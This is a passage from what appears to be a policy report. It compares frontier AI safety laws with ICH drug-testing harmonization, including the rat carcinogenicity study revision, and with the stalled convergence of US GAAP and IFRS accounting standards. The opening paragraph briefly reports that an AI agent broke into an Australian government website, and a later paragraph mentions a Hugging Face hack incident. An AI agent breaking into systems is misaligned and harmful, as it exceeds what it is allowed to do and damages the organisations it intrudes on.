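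Other governments in the region are still deciding which rules to adopt. In November 2026 Australia announced plans for mandatory independent assessments, incident reports and a new regulator, as 김 reports. OpenAI had told the Australian government in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website, and the government thought it had been given too little information. The plan closely resembles the newer American laws, but the government said it was acting because of the danger from AI agents, so it may simply agree with those laws.

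South Korea may soon provide a more direct test of whether a shared threshold keeps a government from adopting a rule it prefers. A working group that the ministry set up in March 2026 is reviewing the AI Basic Act, and BSA, which takes part, expects it to consider whether training compute is still the right trigger. The shared threshold would be having that effect if the group came to prefer a test of capabilities but the ministry kept 10²⁶ because California uses it.

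## Harmonized drug testing rules as a precedent

Frontier AI laws are too new to show how a shared design works over the long term, but drug regulators have shared testing rules for more than thirty years. In April 1990, regulators and drug industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). By 2021 it had produced 67 guidelines and standards, on subjects from the purity of ingredients to the conduct of clinical trials, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021).

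The founders' most urgent problem was stability data, which show how long a drug keeps. Each region had its own requirements, so a company selling in all three had to run several studies of the same drug.

### How ICH makes and changes a rule

Any ICH member or observer can propose a topic. A management committee recommends some of the proposals, and an assembly of the members decides which to take up. A small group then writes a concept paper describing the problem.

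The guideline goes through five steps. First, experts from regulators and industry agree on a technical text. Second, all members, including industry, seek consensus on the text, and the regulators alone vote to adopt it as a draft. Third, the regulators consult the public in their own regions, and the experts revise the text. Fourth, the regulators alone vote to adopt the final version. Fifth, each regulator puts it into effect at home.

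Adopted guidelines are recommendations, but ICH's regulators have committed to implementing them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, publishes them as its own guidance. A regulator must already apply three of the guidelines to join. ICH has also surveyed drug companies to check whether its members follow the guidelines, and it used one survey to help decide which regulators could stand for election to its management committee in 2021.

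Once members have approved a text, FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024) allows only minor editorial changes, because anything more substantial needs every party's approval again. Hironobu Hiyoshi of Japan's drug manufacturers' association writes in the anniversary publication that regulators should also avoid adding their own requirements. By that standard, Illinois's audit rule would be a poor implementation of California's law.

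### One file for many regulators

ICH's best-known product is the Common Technical Document, a standard layout for the file a company submits when it wants to sell a new drug. ICH approved the layout in November 2000. The file has five modules: regional paperwork, summaries, manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical studies. Only the first is specific to a region, so a company can reuse much of the rest.

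The format became mandatory in the EU and Japan in July 2003 and "strongly recommended" in the United States, according to EUPATI's *Format of the Submission*, a patient training page. RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a professional society's textbook, lists 11 jurisdictions that accepted the electronic version by early 2025, including China and Saudi Arabia.

The document standardizes where information goes, but regulators can still ask for different information, so the files for two regions may differ. Safety frameworks in Europe and California similarly share headings but differ in some of their contents. Regulators can use a format like this even when they disagree on substance, so the fact that it can last for decades is little evidence of lock-in.

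Most of the published praise for ICH comes from people who helped run it. In the anniversary publication, former officials and industry representatives say that thanks to its guidelines, companies no longer had to repeat studies in each country and patients got drugs sooner. The first claim is plausible, since a company can submit one set of data to several regulators, but the contributors don't measure how much time or money this saved. One of them, Lembit Rägo, who leads an international medical sciences council, called for a fund for research on the guidelines' effects.

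Some changes to the tests are easier to verify. ICH cut the longest toxicity studies in non-rodents from 12 months to nine. It also let companies replace a two-year cancer study in at least 500 mice with a six-month study in fewer than half as many genetically modified mice.

### The two-year rat study

The US National Cancer Institute developed two-year cancer tests in rats in the 1960s. ICH made them part of its common rules in 1997, generally for drugs that patients would take for six months or longer. Companies also had to test such drugs in mice and could use a shorter study for that, but they could not replace the two-year rat study.

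Rats can develop tumors through mechanisms that don't operate in people. Omeprazole and similar acid-reducing drugs caused stomach tumors in rats and at first carried prominent warnings. Later evidence from patients was reassuring enough that pharmacies now sell these drugs without a prescription.

In 2011, industry scientists published an analysis of 182 drugs from 13 companies. They looked for three warning signs in the shorter tests: suspicious tissue changes, hormonal effects and genetic damage. The absence of all three correctly predicted a tumor-free result in 82 percent of the two-year rat studies they evaluated. The tumors in the remaining studies were of doubtful relevance to humans.

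ICH began revising the guideline in 2012 but wanted to test the idea on drugs whose results nobody yet knew. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. A company took a drug whose rat study was planned or under way and, without seeing any results, predicted what the study would find and whether it would be worth doing. Regulators from the EU, Japan and the United States, later joined by Canada and Switzerland, made their own assessments without knowing which company or drug was involved. When the rat study was finished, they compared its results with the predictions.

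Submissions opened in August 2013 and closed in December 2017, and the evaluation ended in December 2020. Companies submitted 49 drugs, of which 45 had complete data.

| Regulators' view before the results | Drugs | Tumors linked to the drug | No such tumors | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to cause cancer in humans; rat study unnecessary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain; rat study useful | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
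| Likely to cause tumors in rats but not humans; rat study unnecessary | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Unlikely to cause tumors in either; rat study unnecessary | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The last two rows cover the 24 drugs for which at least one regulator agreed with the company that human risk was low and the rat study unnecessary. The regulators were unanimous on only 12 of them, so Bourcier and colleagues concluded that companies could have avoided about 27 percent of the 45 rat studies. The figure may not hold for new drugs in general, because companies chose which drugs to submit.

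In one of those 12 unanimous judgments, the company and the regulators missed a warning sign. A heart drug caused uterine cancer in rats at about twice the exposure expected in patients. An earlier six-month study had shown that the drug made rats' uteruses heavier, which the regulators now consider a possible risk factor. ICH therefore had some reason to be cautious about dropping the rat cancer study.

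ICH released a draft revision in May 2021 and announced the final text in August 2022 (Eglovitch, 2022, *ICH signs off on carcinogenicity testing addendum*). The revision lets companies argue from other evidence that a particular drug doesn't need the rat study.

The common rule had lasted 25 years, and revising it took ten. But regulators spent much of that decade waiting for animal studies, and one working alone would also have had to wait if it wanted the same evidence. Sharing the rule added some work, since one aim of the evaluation was to find out whether the regulators would agree. Canada also couldn't take part until it signed a confidentiality agreement in 2015.

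### The strictest regulator decides

The revision hasn't removed the need for regulators to agree. ICH doesn't review individual drugs, so a company has to ask each regulator separately to waive the rat study. Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, who represented industry in the revision, point out in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (2024) that a single refusal means the company must do the study.

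The evaluation gives a rough idea of how much this matters. On the ground that human risk was low, a company could have skipped 24 of the 45 studies if it had to satisfy only the most lenient regulator, but only 12 if it had to satisfy every regulator.

A late refusal would be especially damaging. A rat study uses 500 to 700 animals and can take up to four years to plan, run and report. If a company asks for waivers two years before it plans to submit its drug for approval, and one regulator refuses, the submission could be delayed by two years. A cautious company might therefore start the rat study even if it expects every regulator to grant a waiver.

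This differs from the coordination game described earlier, in which a jurisdiction that leaves alone is worse off. A regulator that waives the rat study alone loses little, but it also achieves little, because companies still have to do the study for everyone else. The rule can survive because regulators have little reason to drop it alone. A US state would likewise achieve little if it alone repealed its safety framework duty.

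### Three versions of good clinical practice

ICH's guideline on good clinical practice sets out the duties of the companies, doctors and ethics boards involved in clinical trials. ICH adopted it in 1996 and didn't publish a second version until 2016. That version inserted new material into the existing text as an "integrated addendum". In 2018 ICH proposed a more thorough "renovation" to suit a wider range of studies and data sources, and the third version followed in 2025.

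These dates fit the theory that additions are easier than replacements, but they are weak evidence for it. A guideline may go unchanged for twenty years because it works. More agencies and companies also relied on this guideline by the time ICH rewrote it. It is one of three that a regulator must apply before joining ICH, which grew from 8 members in 2015 to 18 in June 2021. Each new member brought an agency and local companies that had already organized their trials around the existing text. ICH still rewrote it, so these switching costs were not prohibitive.

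### The FDA moves first

On April 10, 2025, the FDA announced a plan to reduce animal testing, starting with monoclonal antibodies, which are drugs made from laboratory-designed proteins. Gibson Dunn's *FDA's Roadmap to Reducing Preclinical Animal Safety Studies* called the plan a significant departure from decades of agency practice. The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* proposes replacing some animal studies with computer models, tests on cells, and "organ-on-a-chip" systems that imitate human organs.

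A year later, the FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reported that new policies had eliminated unnecessary six-month primate studies for monoclonal antibodies. The agency had also expanded its use of the approach that can replace rat studies. ICH's guideline on biotechnology drugs already covered the length of long-term toxicity studies, so the FDA was changing its practice on a subject that ICH had harmonized.

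The FDA could do this because its guidance is only a recommendation, and the change had no obvious downside for the agency. Companies can still run a primate study if another regulator wants one. A company that sells an antibody only in the United States can skip the study, but one that sells it worldwide must still run it until the other regulators agree. The FDA seems to want other regulators to follow, since its report lists formal international alignment among the year's achievements. Because it is a large regulator, it is also more likely than a small one to get others to follow.

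The FDA acted much faster than ICH had on the rat study, but the two cases aren't equivalent, because ICH spent years testing predictions against completed studies, while the FDA encouraged companies to submit data from newer methods as those methods developed. The FDA also loosened its requirements, so its departure doesn't show what an incompatible one would cost. If the agency had refused animal data and demanded organ-chip results that Europe and Japan ignored, companies would have had to run two testing programs.

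ICH members have also kept smaller differences for years. The FDA has a process for reviewing the design of a rat cancer study before it begins, which other regions don't have. Regulators use different statistical methods to analyze tumor counts, which is one reason a result can be unclear. In the evaluation, regulators found eight rat studies unclear, seven of which the companies had reported as negative. These differences cause extra work, but they haven't stopped companies from using the same study in several regions.

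### Comparing drugs with AI

Departing from a shared rule should be much less of a burden for AI developers than for drug companies. Drug regulators rely on the same expensive studies, and a company can't sell a drug until they approve it, so an incompatible rule could add years of work and delay a launch. A second AI safety framework mostly takes staff time, and neither the EU code nor the three state laws require a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. AI regulation would become more like drug regulation if governments began to require particular tests before release and accepted one another's results.

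ICH has a standing body through which its members can negotiate a replacement for an old rule and adopt it jointly, so no member has to go first and hope that the others follow. Governments with frontier AI laws have no equivalent, and in this respect their rules could be harder to change than ICH's. If California, New York and Illinois all came to prefer a different compute threshold, each legislature would have to pass its own bill.

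Without a common procedure, governments also can't veto each other's changes. California could make incidents like the Hugging Face hack reportable without asking New York or Brussels, while an ICH member would need the other members' approval to change a shared text. AI rules should therefore diverge more easily than drug guidelines. Duties such as Illinois's audit can spread state by state, without the pressure ICH puts on its members to avoid local additions. This makes the template easier to strengthen, but companies could face many slightly different duties, with no joint body responsible for reconciling them.

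Drug guidelines often specify a particular test, which can become outdated as the science improves. Much of the frontier safety template is more flexible, because a developer can replace an old test in its safety framework without a change in the law. The American states set the compute thresholds and define reportable incidents in statute, so these provisions are more likely to become outdated, as the rat study did.

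It may also be harder to find out that an AI rule has become useless. Drug regulators could compare predictions with the results of 45 rat studies, and they had hundreds of earlier studies to draw on. AI developers could likewise predict the results of a safety test before running it, which would show whether the test added information but not whether it prevented the rare catastrophes that the laws address.

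## The failed merger of US and international accounting standards

In September 2002, the board that writes accounting rules for American companies and the board that writes them for much of the rest of the world agreed to make their rules compatible. They worked together for more than a decade, then stopped with both rulebooks still in use. Unlike the drug regulators in ICH, they never produced a common text that everyone had to follow.

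American companies use US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (US GAAP). The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes them under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US capital markets. About 160 countries now use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London. Since 2005, the EU has required IFRS for companies listed on its markets. Both sets of standards set out how a company measures its profit, debts and assets, but the same business can report different profits under each. US GAAP is generally more detailed and has more numerical cutoffs.

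### From Norwalk to the 2012 report

In *The Norwalk Agreement* (2002), FASB and IASB pledged to make their standards "fully compatible as soon as is practicable" and to keep them compatible. According to the *Journal of Accountancy*, people generally took this to mean that a company following US GAAP would also comply with IFRS. In 2006 the boards signed a second memorandum, which *CFO* described as a roadmap for developing common standards by 2008.

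The memorandum was also meant to help end an expensive requirement. A foreign company that sold shares in the United States but prepared its accounts under its own country's rules had to publish a reconciliation showing how its profit and shareholders' equity would differ under US GAAP. The EU was planning a similar requirement for American companies in Europe, but it granted them an exemption. IAS Plus' *SEC Commissioner discusses IFRS-US GAAP reconciliation* (2007) records that SEC commissioner Paul Atkins welcomed the exemption as a step toward mutual recognition.

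In November 2007 the SEC voted unanimously to accept IFRS accounts from foreign companies without a reconciliation to US GAAP. The final rule, *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (SEC, 2008), required an auditor to confirm that the company had followed the IASB's own text. A company that could show compliance only with a national variation still had to reconcile, which gave countries a reason not to change the text.

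The rule at first helped about 140 of the 1,100 foreign companies registered with the SEC. The SEC estimated that together they would save about $4.7 million in outside fees and 3,900 hours of staff time, or around $34,000 and 28 hours each. Companies that commented on these estimates thought they were too low. The SEC expected more companies to benefit as other countries adopted IFRS, including Canada, which had about 500 companies registered with the SEC.

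Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chair, asked why a foreign company should be able to choose between the rulebooks when an otherwise identical American company could not. In November 2008 the SEC published its *Roadmap for the Potential Use of Financial Statements*, which set seven milestones, including better standards and secure funding for the IASB's parent foundation. If the project met these milestones, the SEC would decide in 2011 whether to make American companies use IFRS from 2014. Meanwhile, at least 110 large companies in industries that mostly used IFRS could have switched early.

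The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed less than three weeks after the commissioners approved the roadmap, and the financial crisis took up most of the agency's time. In 2010 a new chair, Mary Schapiro, dropped the early option and had the staff study how the United States might incorporate IFRS. The commission never made the decision it had planned for 2011. International Tax Review's *Lack of convergence delays SEC’s IFRS decision* reports that the SEC's chief accountant blamed the state of the boards' convergence work.

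The staff published their final report in July 2012 without recommending for or against IFRS. Two Republican commissioners who wanted to let companies choose had insisted on an opening note that the SEC had made no policy decision, and the SEC has not made one since.

### Revenue, leases and loans

The boards kept working on joint standards while the SEC hesitated. Their biggest success was a standard on revenue, which they issued together in 2014. If a phone company sells a handset and two years of service for a single price, it must divide the price between the two and record each share as revenue as it delivers the handset or service. The wording is nearly identical in the two rulebooks, but small differences remain. For example, a company can apply the standard to a contract only if payment is "probable", which means more likely than not under IFRS but requires a higher likelihood under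 US GAAP.

| Subject | US GAAP | IFRS | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (2014) | Record revenue as the company delivers what it promised | Same | Largely the same |
| Leases (2016) | Most leases go on the balance sheet; an ordinary rental still costs the same each year | Most leases go on the balance sheet; the tenant treats nearly all of them as borrowing, with higher costs in early years | Partly the same |
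| Credit losses (IFRS 2014, US GAAP 2016) | Record all expected losses when making the loan | Record one year's losses at first, and the rest if credit risk rises significantly | Different |

The boards diverged most on credit losses. Before the crisis, both rulebooks generally let banks wait for evidence of a loss before recording it. Critics said this had hidden banks' problems, and both boards decided banks should record expected losses earlier. They developed a common approach, but the FASB abandoned it in 2012 after American critics objected.

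Suppose a bank makes 1,000 five-year loans of $1,000 each. It expects ten borrowers to default each year and expects to lose $500 on each default, for a total of $5,000 a year, or $25,000 over five years. (The example ignores interest and early repayment.) Under US GAAP, the bank records the whole $25,000 as a cost when it makes the loans. Under IFRS, it records only the $5,000 from defaults it expects in the next 12 months.

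After a year in which losses match the forecast, a recession doubles each bank's loss forecast for the remaining four years to $10,000 a year. The American bank has $20,000 left in its reserve and adds another $20,000. The bank using IFRS has used up its reserve and must now record all $40,000 of the losses it expects over the rest of the loans' lives. Both banks have now recorded $45,000 in total, but the American bank recorded more than half of it at the start, while the IFRS bank recorded nearly all of it in the recession.

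Under US GAAP, a bank reports a loss on a sound new loan before it has earned the interest that is supposed to cover the risk, while under IFRS it may have to report a sudden large loss when it can least afford one. The boards were trying to solve the same problem and had worked together for years, so they diverged because they disagreed on the merits and neither would give up its position for the sake of a common rule.

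### Why the SEC kept US GAAP

The most obvious objection to switching was its cost. The SEC estimated that each of the 110 companies in its early group would spend about $32 million over its first three years of filings, for a total of $3.5 billion. It assumed a cost of 0.125 percent of revenue, higher than the 0.05 percent a study had found typical for listed EU companies, because American companies have to file more years of audited accounts and meet stricter rules on internal controls.

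Countries that did switch found the cost manageable. In its reply to the SEC staff, the IFRS Foundation (2012), the IASB's parent body, cites a survey of 146 people about Canadian companies' preparations. Of those surveyed, 68 percent reported a budget of C$500,000 or less. In Korea the estimated cost was $250,000 for a company outside finance and $2.4 million for a financial company. Most of these companies were far smaller than those in the SEC's early group, so the dollar amounts aren't directly comparable. Smaller companies in Europe spent 0.31 percent of a year's turnover on switching, so switching could have cost small American companies a larger share of turnover than the SEC estimated for large ones.

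Keeping US GAAP also cost American companies money, because they still had to apply the new joint standards. One multinational told the SEC that adopting four of these standards could cost it more than $400 million if it had to apply them fully to past years. The United States was evidently willing to impose large accounting costs on its companies, so the expense of switching to international standards can't fully explain why it kept its own.

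American law also made switching harder. Many federal and state laws, regulations and private contracts refer to US GAAP, as Minke-Girard told accountants on behalf of the SEC's staff in *Remarks Before the 2012 AICPA Conference on Current SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2012). A loan agreement may, for instance, require a company to keep its debt below three times its profit, as measured under US GAAP. If the company switched to new accounting standards, it could breach the agreement without any change in its business.

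Tax caused a further problem. When prices rise, many American companies save tax by assuming they sell their newest, most expensive stock first. Tax law lets them do this only if they use the same method in their published accounts, and IFRS forbids the method. If a shop buys one lamp for $10 and later another for $12, then sells one for $15, its profit is $3 if it counts the newer lamp as sold and $5 if it counts the older one.

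The FASB could have solved most of the legal difficulties by copying IFRS into US GAAP one standard at a time, which would have kept the name that the laws and contracts used. SEC staff proposed a version of this in 2010 and called it "condorsement". Most countries that use IFRS have some procedure for approving each standard, but the IFRS Foundation had found none that had completed a switch standard by standard.

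The proposal also addressed the concern about control, because the FASB could have refused a standard it disliked. *Political Ideology Shapes Reporting Regulation* (Becker, Daske and colleagues, 2025) quotes Luis Aguilar, a Democratic SEC commissioner at the time, as saying that the SEC could intervene with the FASB if necessary but might have no "meaningful impact" on IFRS. Americans held three of the 15 seats on the IASB in 2012. The United States was expected to provide 8 percent of countries' contributions to the IFRS Foundation, although its share based on the size of its economy would have been 20 percent. The foundation relied partly on donations from large accounting firms, which worried the SEC's staff.

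Concern about losing control explains the outcome better than cost does, because switching to the international standards would have reduced American influence even if it had cost companies nothing. This explanation also fits the SEC staff's findings that the vast majority of participants in the US market opposed making the IASB's standards directly binding, but that there was substantial support for other ways of incorporating them.

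The commissioners also disagreed along party lines. Becker and colleagues interviewed a former chair, four former commissioners and nine senior staff members, and compared their accounts with public records. Republicans wanted to give companies a choice, while Democrats feared that IFRS would leave companies too much discretion and that the choice would be hard to reverse. The interviews took place in 2019 and Schapiro declined to take part, so they are better evidence of the commissioners' general views than of her reasons for not calling a vote.

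The Democrats had good reason to worry that a switch to IFRS would be hard to reverse. The SEC's roadmap warned that if enough companies switched early, the cost of returning them to US GAAP might influence the SEC's final decision. To avoid this lock-in, Commissioner Elisse Walter preferred a version of the rule in which companies that switched would keep publishing some US GAAP figures, at an estimated cost of $900,000 a year each. That would have made the new rule less attractive but made it easier to return to US GAAP.

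US GAAP survived partly because of lock-in to a national standard. Accountants had trained in it, companies had built their systems around it, and investors used it to compare thousands of American companies. In this case, the switching costs and network effects described earlier helped keep the United States out of the international standard. US GAAP also survived because Aguilar and many others thought it was the better rulebook.

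### Disputed gains from switching

The SEC staff's report didn't analyze the benefits of using IFRS in the United States, so the IFRS Foundation commissioned Ann Tarca, an accounting professor who had been an academic fellow at the IASB, to review the research. One of the main studies in her review, published by Holger Daske and colleagues in 2008, compared companies that had to adopt IFRS, across 26 countries, with companies that did not. It found that shares became easier to trade and that raising capital became cheaper. A 2012 study by Horton and colleagues found that analysts forecast the results of companies using IFRS more accurately.

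Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to the standards. Many countries began enforcing accounting rules more strictly around the time they adopted IFRS, and either change could have made investors more willing to trade. Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz tried to separate the two in a 2013 study. They found that within the EU, trading became easier only in five countries that had also substantially strengthened enforcement. Hail and Leuz had also worked on the earlier study, which found that the gains were concentrated in countries with strong enforcement.

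The United States had less to gain than most countries from adopting international standards because it already had strict enforcement and a rulebook that investors around the world understood. Even the IFRS Foundation, which had an interest in a switch, acknowledged that the immediate benefits would probably be smaller there. The SEC had to weigh a modest and uncertain gain against billions of dollars in costs and a loss of control.

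### Accepting each other's accounts

The United States has kept separate accounting standards for more than two decades since the Norwalk Agreement, and its companies still raise money from investors worldwide. In 2008 the SEC observed that few of them published IFRS figures voluntarily, perhaps because foreign investors accepted US GAAP. If using separate standards had been a serious handicap, more companies would have had reason to publish IFRS figures. The differences still create extra work, since an investor comparing an American oil company with a European one has to adjust for them, and a multinational may need IFRS accounts for its foreign subsidiaries. The United States could tolerate this because its market was too large for investors to ignore.

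The 2007 decision made it less expensive to keep separate standards. Once foreign companies could use IFRS accounts in New York and American companies could use US GAAP accounts in Europe, they no longer needed a single rulebook to avoid preparing reconciliations. Some investors had warned that accepting IFRS would slow or even halt the boards' joint work, but the SEC replied that investors' demand for comparable accounts would keep it going. The boards did finish the revenue standard seven years later, but the decision had removed one of the strongest reasons to settle their remaining differences.

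Equivalence of this kind could also replace harmonization in AI regulation. The EU could accept a safety framework written for California, for example, much as SB 53 lets California accept reports made under a federal rule. The developer would save work, but the AI Office would have to assess a document that might not cover large-scale manipulation. The SEC could rely on a single IFRS text and an auditor's opinion that a company had followed it. A regulator that accepted safety frameworks written for another government would have neither, because each developer sets its own thresholds and most of the laws don't require an audit.

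Equivalence can also be withdrawn. In September 2025 Atkins, by then the SEC's chair, said the agency might review the 2007 decision if the IASB didn't receive "full, stable funding", according to Ho, in *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies' Use of Global Accounting Standards in US*. He worried that the IFRS Foundation's newer sustainability standards board would divert money and attention from accounting. Dennis Beresford, a former FASB chair, told Ho that convergence "no longer seems to be an imperative" and that the SEC should consider requiring reconciliations again. Jack Ciesielski, an accounting analyst, wanted them back because they had shown how much results differed under the two rulebooks. If the SEC required reconciliations again, foreign companies that had relied on its acceptance for almost two decades would have to rebuild the systems and expertise to produce them.
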